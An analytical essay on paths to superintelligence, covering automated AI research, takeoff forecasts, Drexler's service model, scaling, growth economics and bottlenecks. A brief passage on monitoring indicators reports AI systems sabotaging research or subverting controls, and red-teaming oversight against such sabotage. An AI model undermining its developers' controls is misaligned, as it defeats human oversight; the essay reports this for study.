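Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies with thresholds for AI R&D, and both companies may now have crossed one. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the policy with her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already reached that threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands in relation to the policy.

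OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it mainly as a model for professional and scientific work. But its safety documentation, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it "High" for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with that rating, which Sol did not reach.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy defined "High" as an effect comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, which is far from full automation. The next level, "Critical", required AI that could do all AI R&D by itself, or that for several months in a row let OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A doubled pace like the one METR found at Anthropic would be well short of that fivefold speedup.

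### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Better tools could double the speed of research once and have no further effect, so a faster pace does not show that progress has become self-sustaining.

Naam estimates that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This would correspond to a value between 0.1 and 0.2 for Burtsev's reproduction number, where 1 is the threshold. Suppose that AI's help raises the quality of its software by 10%. At 0.2, the improved AI brings a further gain of 2%, then another 0.4%, and so on. The gains quickly shrink, and the total approaches 12.5%. At 0.1, it approaches about 11%.

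Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but thinks this process would still face diminishing returns. He is sceptical that it would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

His estimate relies on data from before METR's report, and METR's findings make it look somewhat too pessimistic. If AI has already made one company's progress about 1.6 times as fast, largely within a year, better models seem to add a good deal to research. But he could still be right. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, even if no faster than before, and that growth can hide diminishing returns. A loop driven by software alone would have to keep accelerating without additional compute.

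*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a mathematical model to address the same question, which METR describes as "whether feedback effects could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration". Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion. They think gains from newer systems are probably approaching it and expect the gap to keep narrowing because automation is advancing quickly.

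Their reply matters because even a large gap can close soon. If the strength of the loop doubled every six months, a fivefold gap would take about 14 months to close and a tenfold gap about 20. If it doubled every two years, those gaps would take about 4.6 and 6.6 years. If it levelled off, for example because the remaining tasks depended on human judgement, the gaps might never close. The rise in Claude's share from under 1% to 26% suggests a fast trend, but a share of work cannot exceed 100%, and nobody has measured how the strength of the loop changes as that share rises.

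METR examined algorithms, data, and compute for both training and experiments, and found no evidence of a major obstacle that might stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis from the public report.

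## Routes to superintelligence that bypass AGI or its research

In the usual account of the singularity, AGI has to exist before superintelligence can, and AGI then has to do the research that produces superintelligence. The first claim would be false if an AI that was excellent at AI research but poor at most other things built a superintelligence before anyone had an AGI. Even if AGI did come first, the second claim would be false if developers reached superintelligence mainly through human research and larger computers.

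### AI researchers that are not AGIs

To speed up AI R&D, an AI system needs only the abilities used in that work. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why companies may automate this work before most other work. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and much of it has clear measures of success. A company that automates it gains a large advantage over its competitors. AI companies also know their own work best and have detailed records of it, but not of teaching or accountancy.

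Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe a series of such systems in *Takeoff Forecast*. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence. The table lists their four milestones, with their guess at how much faster software would progress with each system than with people alone.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Speed-up |
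|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, 30 times as fast | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, beating the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the company's median | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, beating the best professional by twice the gap between the best and the median | 2,000 |

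The gaps are ratios, so if the best researcher is worth three median ones, a superintelligent AI researcher is worth nine of the best. For the first three milestones, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. AGI is not one of the milestones, and only the last one requires any ability outside AI research. Superintelligence is defined by comparison with individual professionals, which is closer to Bostrom's definition than to DeepMind's.

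The superhuman coder speeds up coding about a hundredfold but research progress only fivefold, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the fivefold figure by multiplying several smaller gains. Fast coding lets a company move its chips to whichever project is most urgent (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more in each run (1.1 to 1.5). After a small reduction because copies of the coder share blind spots, the product is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

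The estimate for the superhuman AI researcher starts with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast. Each person has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work, so progress is only about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers triples that, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by 2.5. The similarity of the copies then cuts the result by about half, so progress ends up 26 times as fast.

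These numbers are mostly guesses. The figure of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight people, and another method gave a speed-up of 417, which the two forecasters rejected as too high. A later version of the forecast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), starts with an "automated coder", which fully automates coding. It puts that milestone about three to five years later than the earlier model did, largely because it predicts smaller speed-ups before then. The later date weakens the case for an early start, but the order of the milestones does not depend on the exact figures.

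A specialised system might not have to automate the whole research process either. Burtsev points out that most of an AI's potential contribution can reach the next system even with many people still involved, as long as they check and integrate its work efficiently. People could then supply the abilities the system lacked. For example, a system that designed excellent experiments but could not negotiate with a data supplier would need only a few people to negotiate for it.

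### Whether AI research requires general ability

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that companies may automate it only after they have automated most ordinary work. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the abilities are broad, but still expect companies to automate AI research early because the incentives are strong, the data is easily available and the work is purely cognitive. They also note that coding has been one of the jobs most open to automation so far.

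The coding example only partly supports them, because a computer can test a program much more easily than it can judge a research idea. Their forecast allows for this difference, with a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or very close to one, and a 55% chance that it would only need training on new kinds of task. In the remaining 30%, the missing step is a scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples. If that advance also let AI learn most other jobs, general ability and research ability would arrive together, much as Erdil and Barnett expect.

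Some evidence suggests that AI can learn parts of research judgement separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Another system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, though Chan and colleagues caution that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. The two NeurIPS projects that the original authors rejected are evidence to the contrary. Choosing between two ideas is also much easier than directing a research programme for a year.

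Part of the dispute is about the definition of "AGI", so two people could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether AGI came first. A system that could run an AI research project for months without help would have to read unfamiliar papers, make plans, notice its own mistakes and explain its results. With those abilities, it would probably outperform the median human at most cognitive tasks, since the median human is not an expert in most of them, and so be an AGI by DeepMind's definition. Under a stricter definition, such as AI that can do any professional's job, the same system might fail to qualify because it could not run a classroom or cross-examine a witness.

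If AI research is automated early, an intelligence explosion could begin while most offices still work much as they do today. But if Erdil and Barnett are right, AI would first take over a large share of ordinary jobs, which everyone would notice.

A process that begins with a specialized AI system must produce general ability at some point to lead to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues note that an intelligence explosion could produce systems that are superhuman in some fields but not in others. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much of the skill at AI research to transfer to other tasks. They guess that extending it to every cognitive task would take about half as much improvement as getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. The research system might also train a separate, general system that was better than people from the start, in which case there would be no separate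 stage of roughly human-level AGI.

### Superintelligence as a collection of services

All of these scenarios end with a single general system. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that superintelligence does not have to take that form. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes comprehensive AI services, a model in which many systems each do a limited task, such as translating a text or diagnosing a disease.

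Developing AI also consists of tasks, so services can do it too. Suppose a hospital needs a program that detects a rare eye disease, and none exists. One service gathers and labels eye scans, a second proposes designs, a third trains the candidates and a fourth tests them. The result is one more specialised service. None of the four has to understand medicine in general or pursue any goal beyond its own task. The collection is still general, because it can produce whatever service is missing. Drexler made the same point in his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, where he said that the C for "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as the G in AGI.

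In a summary of the report, Shah (2019) explains that automating AI R&D in this way could cause an intelligence explosion before anyone built an AGI agent. Drexler does not claim that such agents are impossible. In a sentence quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he calls agents "a class of service-providing products" and denies that they are needed to drive progress.

Whether this route avoids AGI depends on what counts as one system. A collection of services like AlphaFold, one for every field, could meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence, which allows for many separate parts. The collection would then be both an AGI and a superintelligence, even if none of its parts were either.

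The most serious problem for Drexler's account is how AI has developed since 2019. The account suggests separate systems for separate tasks, but companies now use the same large language model for translation, programming and medical questions, often changing only its instructions. His later essay, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, takes these models into account and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The two positions are consistent, since a service can contain a general model. But if one component of such a system is an AGI, the system is no longer an example of superintelligence arriving without AGI.

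Tasks that span several services are another difficulty. A patient's eye trouble might be a side effect of a diabetes drug that another department prescribed, and some part of the system has to detect the connection. If problems are varied enough, the part that coordinates the services may need almost as much general ability as an AGI. Customers may also want an agent they can leave alone with an open-ended goal, such as making a business profitable, and companies would have good commercial reasons to sell one.

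An agent could form without anyone intending to build it. Genewein and colleagues suggest that many cooperating AI systems, such as those in a fully automated corporation, could together pursue aims that none of them has individually. They are describing AGIs, but the same might be true of less general services. Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, thinks services may be safer and easier to control than agents, but still worries that people could misuse them.

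### Societies of people and AI

The collection could also include people. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas see intelligence growing through societies of humans and AI systems. On this view, the next explosion would resemble the growth of a civilisation more than the construction of one very intelligent machine.

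This kind of growth has precedents. Genewein and colleagues mention an argument that bureaucracies and markets are already a form of artificial intelligence, because they solve problems that no member could solve alone.

The human members would limit how fast such a society could work. If 1,000 scientists can each check ten results a day, the society can approve only 10,000 results a day, however many AI agents produce them. Letting the agents check one another could speed it up, but people would then matter less. If the society performed just as well without people, its AI systems would already be a superintelligence on their own. If it performed much worse without them, the superhuman ability would belong to people and machines together, which is not superintelligence by most definitions. The society could still change the world faster than any person could follow.

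### Routes that start with the human brain

Three of the four routes that Vinge listed in 1993 involve people: computer networks that become superhumanly intelligent together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* describes an enhanced brain as combining human intuition and creativity with a computer's processing power and access to information. It adds that a smartphone user already has abilities that would amaze a visitor from 1993.

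These routes have lost support because smartphones have connected billions of people to the same network for years, and the network has not become superintelligent. Its main contribution to machine intelligence so far has been the text that companies use to train language models.

Brain implants could exchange data with a computer faster than fingers and eyes do. But Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the eyes already supply far more information than a person can think about, so a faster connection would do little to improve thinking. The computer could do the thinking instead, but the person might then become unnecessary. In chess, teams of people and programs could beat programs playing alone for some years, but programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

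Genetic selection could raise intelligence, but each generation has to grow up before it can help design the next. The example based on Chalmers's argument reached superintelligence after 49 generations, each 10% more intelligent than the last. At 25 years per generation, that would take more than 1,200 years. Drugs would work sooner, but none is known to make an ordinary person much more intelligent.

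Bostrom also discussed brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a human brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and simulate it on a computer. They would not have to understand how the brain produces thought, as long as the copy was accurate enough. The amount of detail makes this difficult. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or roughly 600,000 times as many. A map of the connections also does not fully show how each neuron behaves. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, but still cannot faithfully simulate everything the worm does.

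If brain emulation worked, it would give people most of what they expect from AGI. An emulated researcher would think at human level, and its owners could copy it, run it faster and set it to work on AI. This route would therefore still pass through a human-level stage, even though nobody would have to design an intelligent machine.

Most authors now expect AI to reach superintelligence first. Developers can train and test a new model in months and have enormous sums to spend, while work on the brain depends on living tissue, medical trials and regulators. AI might also speed up the other routes. Chan and colleagues mention, as a more speculative possibility, that AI could accelerate work on brain-computer interfaces that let people think and coordinate much faster. Human enhancement would then result from advanced AI instead of being an alternative to it.

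### Human-led scaling beyond AGI

Even if AGI comes first, superintelligence may not come from the AGI's own research. Human researchers could continue with the methods that produced the AGI. Chess programs improved at about the same pace before and after they overtook the best human players, and people did the research throughout. Chess is a single skill, but it shows that people can make a machine better than themselves without its help.

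Two of the four pathways that Genewein and colleagues describe don't require AGI to do AI research. One is scaling, which means training larger models on more data and using more computing power both to train them and to generate their answers. Test results tend to improve predictably as these inputs grow. Suppose an AGI fails 30% of a set of expert-level tasks, and every tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the failure rate by a third. After three increases, it fails about 9%. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, that would take three years.

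The example assumes that the trend continues and that the tasks cover everything that matters. Researchers disagree about whether more scale brings new abilities suddenly, and some apparent jumps may only reflect how researchers scored the tests. Developers also have to increase inputs such as model size and training data together. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, outperformed larger models because its developers had trained it on more data for its size. The shortage of human writing is therefore a problem for scaling as well as for recursive self-improvement.

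Genewein and colleagues draw some theoretical support for scaling from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and they do so better with more computing power. Training a large model to predict text resembles the predictive part of AIXI, so a system that combined such a model with good planning might go well beyond human level. Genewein and colleagues say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. The simplest approximations of AIXI also need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each further gain.

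The main uncertainty may be how long companies can keep scaling. As models grow, their chips can spend more time exchanging data than calculating, so each additional chip adds less. Cost is another limit, and AGI could help with it without doing any AI research. An AGI that processed insurance claims or wrote business software would earn money, which its developer could spend on larger data centres. Superintelligence would then depend on AGI for income, while people still did the research.

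### A new paradigm

The other pathway is a change in how AI works. Developers now train a large Transformer to predict data that people have produced, refine it in several further stages, and mostly leave its parameters fixed after release. Genewein and colleagues report relatively broad agreement that this approach is not enough even for AGI. Researchers are trying to build models that keep learning after release, work with unlimited amounts of text, and plan by simulating the results of their actions. Genewein and colleagues call such changes evolutions of the current paradigm, and expect AGI to require some of them.

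One such change reduces the computation a model needs to handle long texts. A standard Transformer compares each piece of a text with every other piece, so a text 1,000 times as long takes about a million times as many comparisons. In newer designs such as Mamba, computation grows in proportion to length, so the same text takes about 1,000 times as much. An AI assistant built this way could keep years of a project's records in its working memory.

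A paradigm shift would be more drastic. Genewein and colleagues mention completely new designs, chips that work more like neurons, and training by trial and error from the beginning as possible shifts. People could discover such a method while AI was still below human level, as they discovered the Transformer in 2017. If the new method took AI through the human range in a single training run, as AlphaZero's did in chess, an AGI would have no time to contribute research. Nobody can estimate how likely this is, because predicting a paradigm shift would require knowing much of what researchers have yet to discover.

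### Why the routes would probably run together

Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several of these pathways at once, with gains on one helping the others. For example, more computing power lets a developer run more AI systems that do research, and these may find training methods that get more out of the same chips. If scaling stopped working, developers would probably put more effort into finding a new paradigm.

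This makes it hard to say which pathway is decisive. Suppose superintelligence requires 10,000 times the effective compute of the first AGI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, including a threefold gain from better algorithms, superintelligence arrives in four years without any research by AI. If AGI's research triples the pace of algorithmic progress, the annual gain from algorithms rises from threefold to 27-fold, and superintelligence arrives in about two years. AGI's research roughly halves the wait in this example, but superintelligence would have come without it.

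The conclusion changes if people run out of good ideas. If human-led progress stopped after a hundredfold gain, only AI research could supply the rest. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so there is no good reason to treat AGI's research as necessary. AGI's research is still very likely to contribute, because a company that had an AGI would have little reason not to use it for research.

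### What to watch instead of AGI

If an AI system specialised in AI research can start an intelligence explosion, government emergency rules that take effect only once an expert panel declares that AGI exists could come too late. The panel could still be debating whether current systems are general enough when the explosion begins. It might not have seen the system responsible, because companies use their newest models internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could take place without anyone outside the company knowing.

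One proposal for detecting the onset of an intelligence explosion is to track how much AI contributes to AI research and how fast AI is progressing, for example in algorithmic efficiency. Both measures can change whether or not anyone calls the system an AGI.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues had already proposed more detailed indicators, including the following:

| Indicator | What it tracks |
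|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | How well AI does on research tasks |
| Human–AI comparison trials | How people and AI compare in randomised experiments |
| Staff surveys | How much more productive researchers think AI makes them |
| Researcher time allocation | How researchers divide their time between activities |
| Researcher headcount | How many people do the research |
| Compute distribution | How a company divides its computing power between uses |
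| Capital share | How much R&D money goes to capital instead of labour |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far important choices depend on AI |
| AI permission lists | What AI systems are allowed to do |
| AI subversion incidents | How often AI systems undermine the research process or its controls |
| Oversight retrospectives | Which defects reviewers missed, and for how long |
| Oversight red-teaming | Whether controls catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage the work |

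The indicators are most useful together. A rising capital share may only mean that a company is paying for larger training runs. AI is much more likely to be replacing human labour if the company's researchers also spend less time writing code, its headcount stops growing, and its models improve faster. Chan and colleagues also recommend measuring safety research separately, because AI might speed up work on capabilities while safety work falls behind. They would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research.

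Most of these figures measure how much work AI does or how well people supervise it. They do not directly show whether each improvement leads to a larger one, which is what Burtsev's reproduction number describes. Some would also arrive late, because a retrospective can count a defect only after someone has found it, and by then the defect may have affected the next model.

It is also unclear what level of these indicators should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the proposed metrics have no clear threshold for excessive automation. Anthropic has published figures on its own use of AI in research, but has not said at what level it would impose limits. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that defining an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure it is still future work. A government that wanted to act on these indicators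 would have to choose its own thresholds in advance, such as a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress while AI leads half of the research.

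## What superintelligence would have to do to cause a singularity

Indicators of automated research could show that AI is improving quickly inside a few companies, but a singularity is a break in the history of the wider world. To cause one, a superintelligence would have to turn its ideas into medicines, machines, weapons or institutions faster than people could foresee or steer the results, and that would take a lot of work besides thinking.

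### From an idea to wide use

The table gives round, illustrative times for each step in developing a drug for a slowly progressing liver disease, first with people working as they do today and then with a superintelligence that has to work with the same laboratories, hospitals and regulators.

| Step | Years today | Years with superintelligence | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 4 | 0.5 | Making the molecule and testing how it binds |
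| Tests in cells and animals | 2 | 1 | Watching for delayed harm |
| Trials in people | 6 | 4 | Recruiting patients and waiting for the disease to change |
| Regulatory review | 1 | 0.5 | Officials' decisions |
| Production and wide use | 5 | 3 | Construction, and persuading doctors and patients |
| Total | 18 | 9 | |

The design step becomes eight times as fast, but the whole process only twice as fast. A system a thousand times more intelligent would hardly improve on nine years if it had to follow the same steps, because most of that time is spent waiting, for example for side effects that appear only after two years of treatment.

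The number of new drugs could rise much more than the speed at which each one is developed. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials today never reach patients. If a superintelligence chose candidates so well that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs. It could also work on thousands of diseases at once. Few new drugs would then appear for several years, followed by a very large number in a short time. Regulators could anticipate the increase because every drug would have spent years in trials.

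Other technologies have different slow steps. A new battery material needs mines, furnaces and production lines rather than clinical trials. Software needs almost nothing except thinking and testing, and a company can send it to a billion devices in a day. A superintelligence could therefore change the digital world long before it changed medicine or construction.

### Shortening the slow steps

The case for rapid change is that a superintelligence would also work to speed up the slow steps, and would do so in every field at once. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could put twenty times as many artificial researchers on a problem within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips. Advances in one field would also help others, as when a better microscope speeds up both biology and materials science.

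Simulation could replace some experiments. AlphaFold predicts in minutes protein structures that once took laboratories months or years to determine. If a model of the liver could predict which patients a drug would harm, much of the six-year trial would become unnecessary. But researchers would first have to check the model against real patients, and Genewein and colleagues doubt that complex systems such as organisms, economies and the weather can all be simulated precisely enough.

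Robots could speed up construction by building more robots. Suppose 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, and the new ones join the work. After 20 years there are about a billion. If each doubling takes three months, the same growth takes five years. Such growth requires robots to make every part, including motors and chips, and to mine the materials. If people still make one essential part, the supply of that part limits how fast the number of robots can grow.

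### Conditions for explosive economic growth

Economists have studied what happens when machines can replace workers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) call growth explosive when the world's output in a year is more than 30% above its previous peak. That is about ten times the usual growth rate, and at that pace output doubles in less than three years.

Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In the milder one, growth keeps speeding up but stays finite at every date. This happens in the paper's model if machines do every task needed to produce goods while technology continues to improve, because better machines then produce more machines. In the extreme one, income becomes infinite in finite time, which is a mathematical singularity. This can happen if machines do all the research,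 even if people still produce the goods.

The extreme case requires that ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If doubling research effort doubles what it achieves, r must be above 1, as in the software models, but here r describes the productivity of the whole economy. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate for r of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data on the United States. At that value, automating research alone would not be enough.

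Automating production as well makes the condition much easier to meet. Let k measure how strongly output rises with capital, where capital now includes AI workers and robots. Growth then accelerates towards infinity if

r + k > 1

When k is 1, doubling all the capital doubles output, and any r above zero is enough to make growth explode. With r at 0.32, k has to be above 0.68. Growth would therefore explode if land, energy and other inputs that people cannot easily increase accounted for a fifth of production, so that k is 0.8, but not if they accounted for two-fifths, so that k is 0.6.

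Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any new technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. In their model this requires

c ≤ 150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does the work of one person, and s is the share of income that society invests. At 2023 hardware prices, c is around $15,000 if such a system needs about as much computation as one common estimate for the human brain. Society would then have to invest about 20% of its income, which many countries already do. If the brain's computation is ten times that estimate, society would have to invest all of its income.

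The $15,000 covers computation but not a robot body, so this argument depends on cheap robots almost as much as on cheap intelligence. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000 each. If every AI worker needed one, the required investment would rise to about 83% of income. If robots cost $10,000, it would be about 29%.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that there is about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence, partly because the models are based on economies in which nobody could manufacture workers.

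### Weak links

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter on growth explosions, expects a much slower change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy as a chain of tasks that all have to be done. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. Output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1−s))^(σ / (1−σ))

In this formula, s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. The table shows the resulting gain in output.

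| Tasks with infinite productivity | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour (a third of the economy) | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive cognitive labour raises output by only about 18%. A construction company with unlimited architects and lawyers would still need bricklayers.

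Using a similar model, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate a hundredfold gain when machines take over 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5, while Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a tenfold one. The results differ because Jones and Tonetti leave the other tasks unchanged, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu move all the freed workers and machines into them, which gives the remaining tenth of tasks ten times as much labour and equipment. Reallocating resources this way would also raise the 18% gain from cognitive automation to nearly 80%, if every accountant could become an equally good nurse or electrician. The need for retraining would make the real gain smaller and slower.

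Jones and Tonetti also simulated a future in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without the acceleration. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer sector, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people are always needed for some tasks. If they are always needed for 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks.

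The numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries automated in the past, a step they call heroic. More importantly, they base their forecasts on past automation by technologies such as tractors and computers. A superintelligence could do every cognitive task and design machines for the physical ones, so it might remove weak links much faster than any earlier technology.

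Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with them mainly on this point, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise traces the dispute to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving rapidly and thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects its effect on growth to be modest in the medium term.

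### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025), they reject both utopian and catastrophic accounts that treat AI almost as a separate species, but they do not mean that its effects will be small. They develop the argument on the site AI as Normal Technology, which contrasts their position with a "superintelligence worldview".

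In *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank presentation, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor based on them is an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt what they do to the new possibilities. A model's high benchmark score measures progress only in invention, and Narayanan stresses that it does not show whether a product is useful.

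Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. At first, factory owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors. A more powerful motor would not have saved much of that time.

The comparison is weaker for a superintelligence, which could help people adopt it. It could redesign the factory, write the new procedures and teach the staff. It could also start a new company instead of waiting for an old one to change. But customers, courts and voters would still take time to accept the results, unless the superintelligence could act without their acceptance.

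People can also slow diffusion deliberately. A law that bans AI from hospitals or courtrooms without human supervision creates a weak link that no amount of intelligence can remove. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards are so large. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons but not stopped it. They also cite Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep skilled workers and textile machinery in the country, though smugglers still took out workers, machines and plans.

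The British example shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from foreigners. It is weaker evidence about rules on the use of a technology at home, many of which last for decades. But one large country with few such rules might be enough for explosive growth.

### Returns to more intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested analysing this dispute in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when other things, such as experiments, data or permission, are also scarce. He thought AI might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Even this optimistic forecast is about a tenfold speed-up in research, far less than the speed-up AI could achieve in thinking.

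In the drug example, extra intelligence helps a lot at first by cutting design from four years to six months. After that, faster thinking helps very little, but extra intelligence would still be valuable if it found a way to replace the trials. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow steps to remain, while people who expect a singularity think a superintelligence would find ways around most of them.

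Aghion, Jones and Jones express the same disagreement in a simple model. They divide tasks into cognitive and physical, and suppose that AI improves its own cognitive ability without limit. If physical tasks are essential, the direct effect on output may be modest, and output explodes only if the superintelligence can also keep raising productivity at physical tasks. The economists give an equation in which it can, but note that physical productivity might instead have a fixed maximum. Nobody knows which version is right, and the answer probably differs between tasks.

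Computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, but power plants can't improve nearly as much, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much of a fuel's energy they can turn into electricity. The best gas plants already convert about 60%, so even a plant that converted all of it would produce less than twice as much electricity from the same fuel. A superintelligence could still build more plants or use other sources of energy, but that takes materials and construction time.

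Genewein and colleagues list further limits that would apply to any superintelligence. The examples in the table are partly theirs.

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and computation needs energy |
| Real time | An experiment on a living organism runs at the organism's speed |
| Physical manipulation | Moving and shaping matter takes time, energy and materials |
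| Incomplete knowledge | Measurements have finite precision, which limits prediction and control |
| Computational complexity | Some problems may need far too many steps for any computer |
| Logic | No program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop |

Imprecise measurements seriously limit predictions of chaotic systems. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A superintelligence might be much better than people at predicting markets or politics, but it would face similar limits there.

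These limits rule out omnipotence, but most lie far beyond human ability. Limits on computation, for example, often concern the worst case, and programs find good approximate answers to many problems that are very hard in theory. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list does not settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate. The need for experiments and construction is the limit most relevant to a singularity, because it affects how fast change happens rather than how far it eventually goes.

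### Loss of control without an economic boom

Economic output is an incomplete measure of a singularity. People could lose control of technological change while the economy grew at an ordinary rate, because causing harm can take fewer slow steps than creating something useful. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

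Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes from a model of weak links that AI could become dangerous quickly even if economic growth is slow. If every link is necessary, strengthening one does little good, but breaking one can be disastrous. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to national income, yet help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

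Defence can sometimes be as fast as attack. OpenAI's systems have found nearly a thousand security flaws of one kind in the Linux kernel and drafted fixes for them. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace in largely digital fields, where both can move at the speed of AI. They worry more about fields where only defence has to wait for factories or people.

A superintelligence could thus cause a singularity either by removing enough bottlenecks to transform the whole economy or by gaining decisive power through a few fast actions while most of the economy stayed the same. The evidence on drug trials, factories and weak links is mainly relevant to the first possibility.

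### AGI as cheap labour

The models of explosive growth require machines that can replace workers, but the machines don't have to be more intelligent than those workers. Erdil and Besiroglu's cost condition, for example, assumes AI workers only as productive as an average American worker. If their argument is sound, AGI could transform the economy by being plentiful and cheap.

The economist Robin Hanson described such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its workers are brain emulations, which employers copy from the best human workers and run at high speed. Hanson thought this economy might double in size every month or so. His estimate assumes brain emulation, which does not exist, but any human-level worker that a company can copy would have much the same effect.

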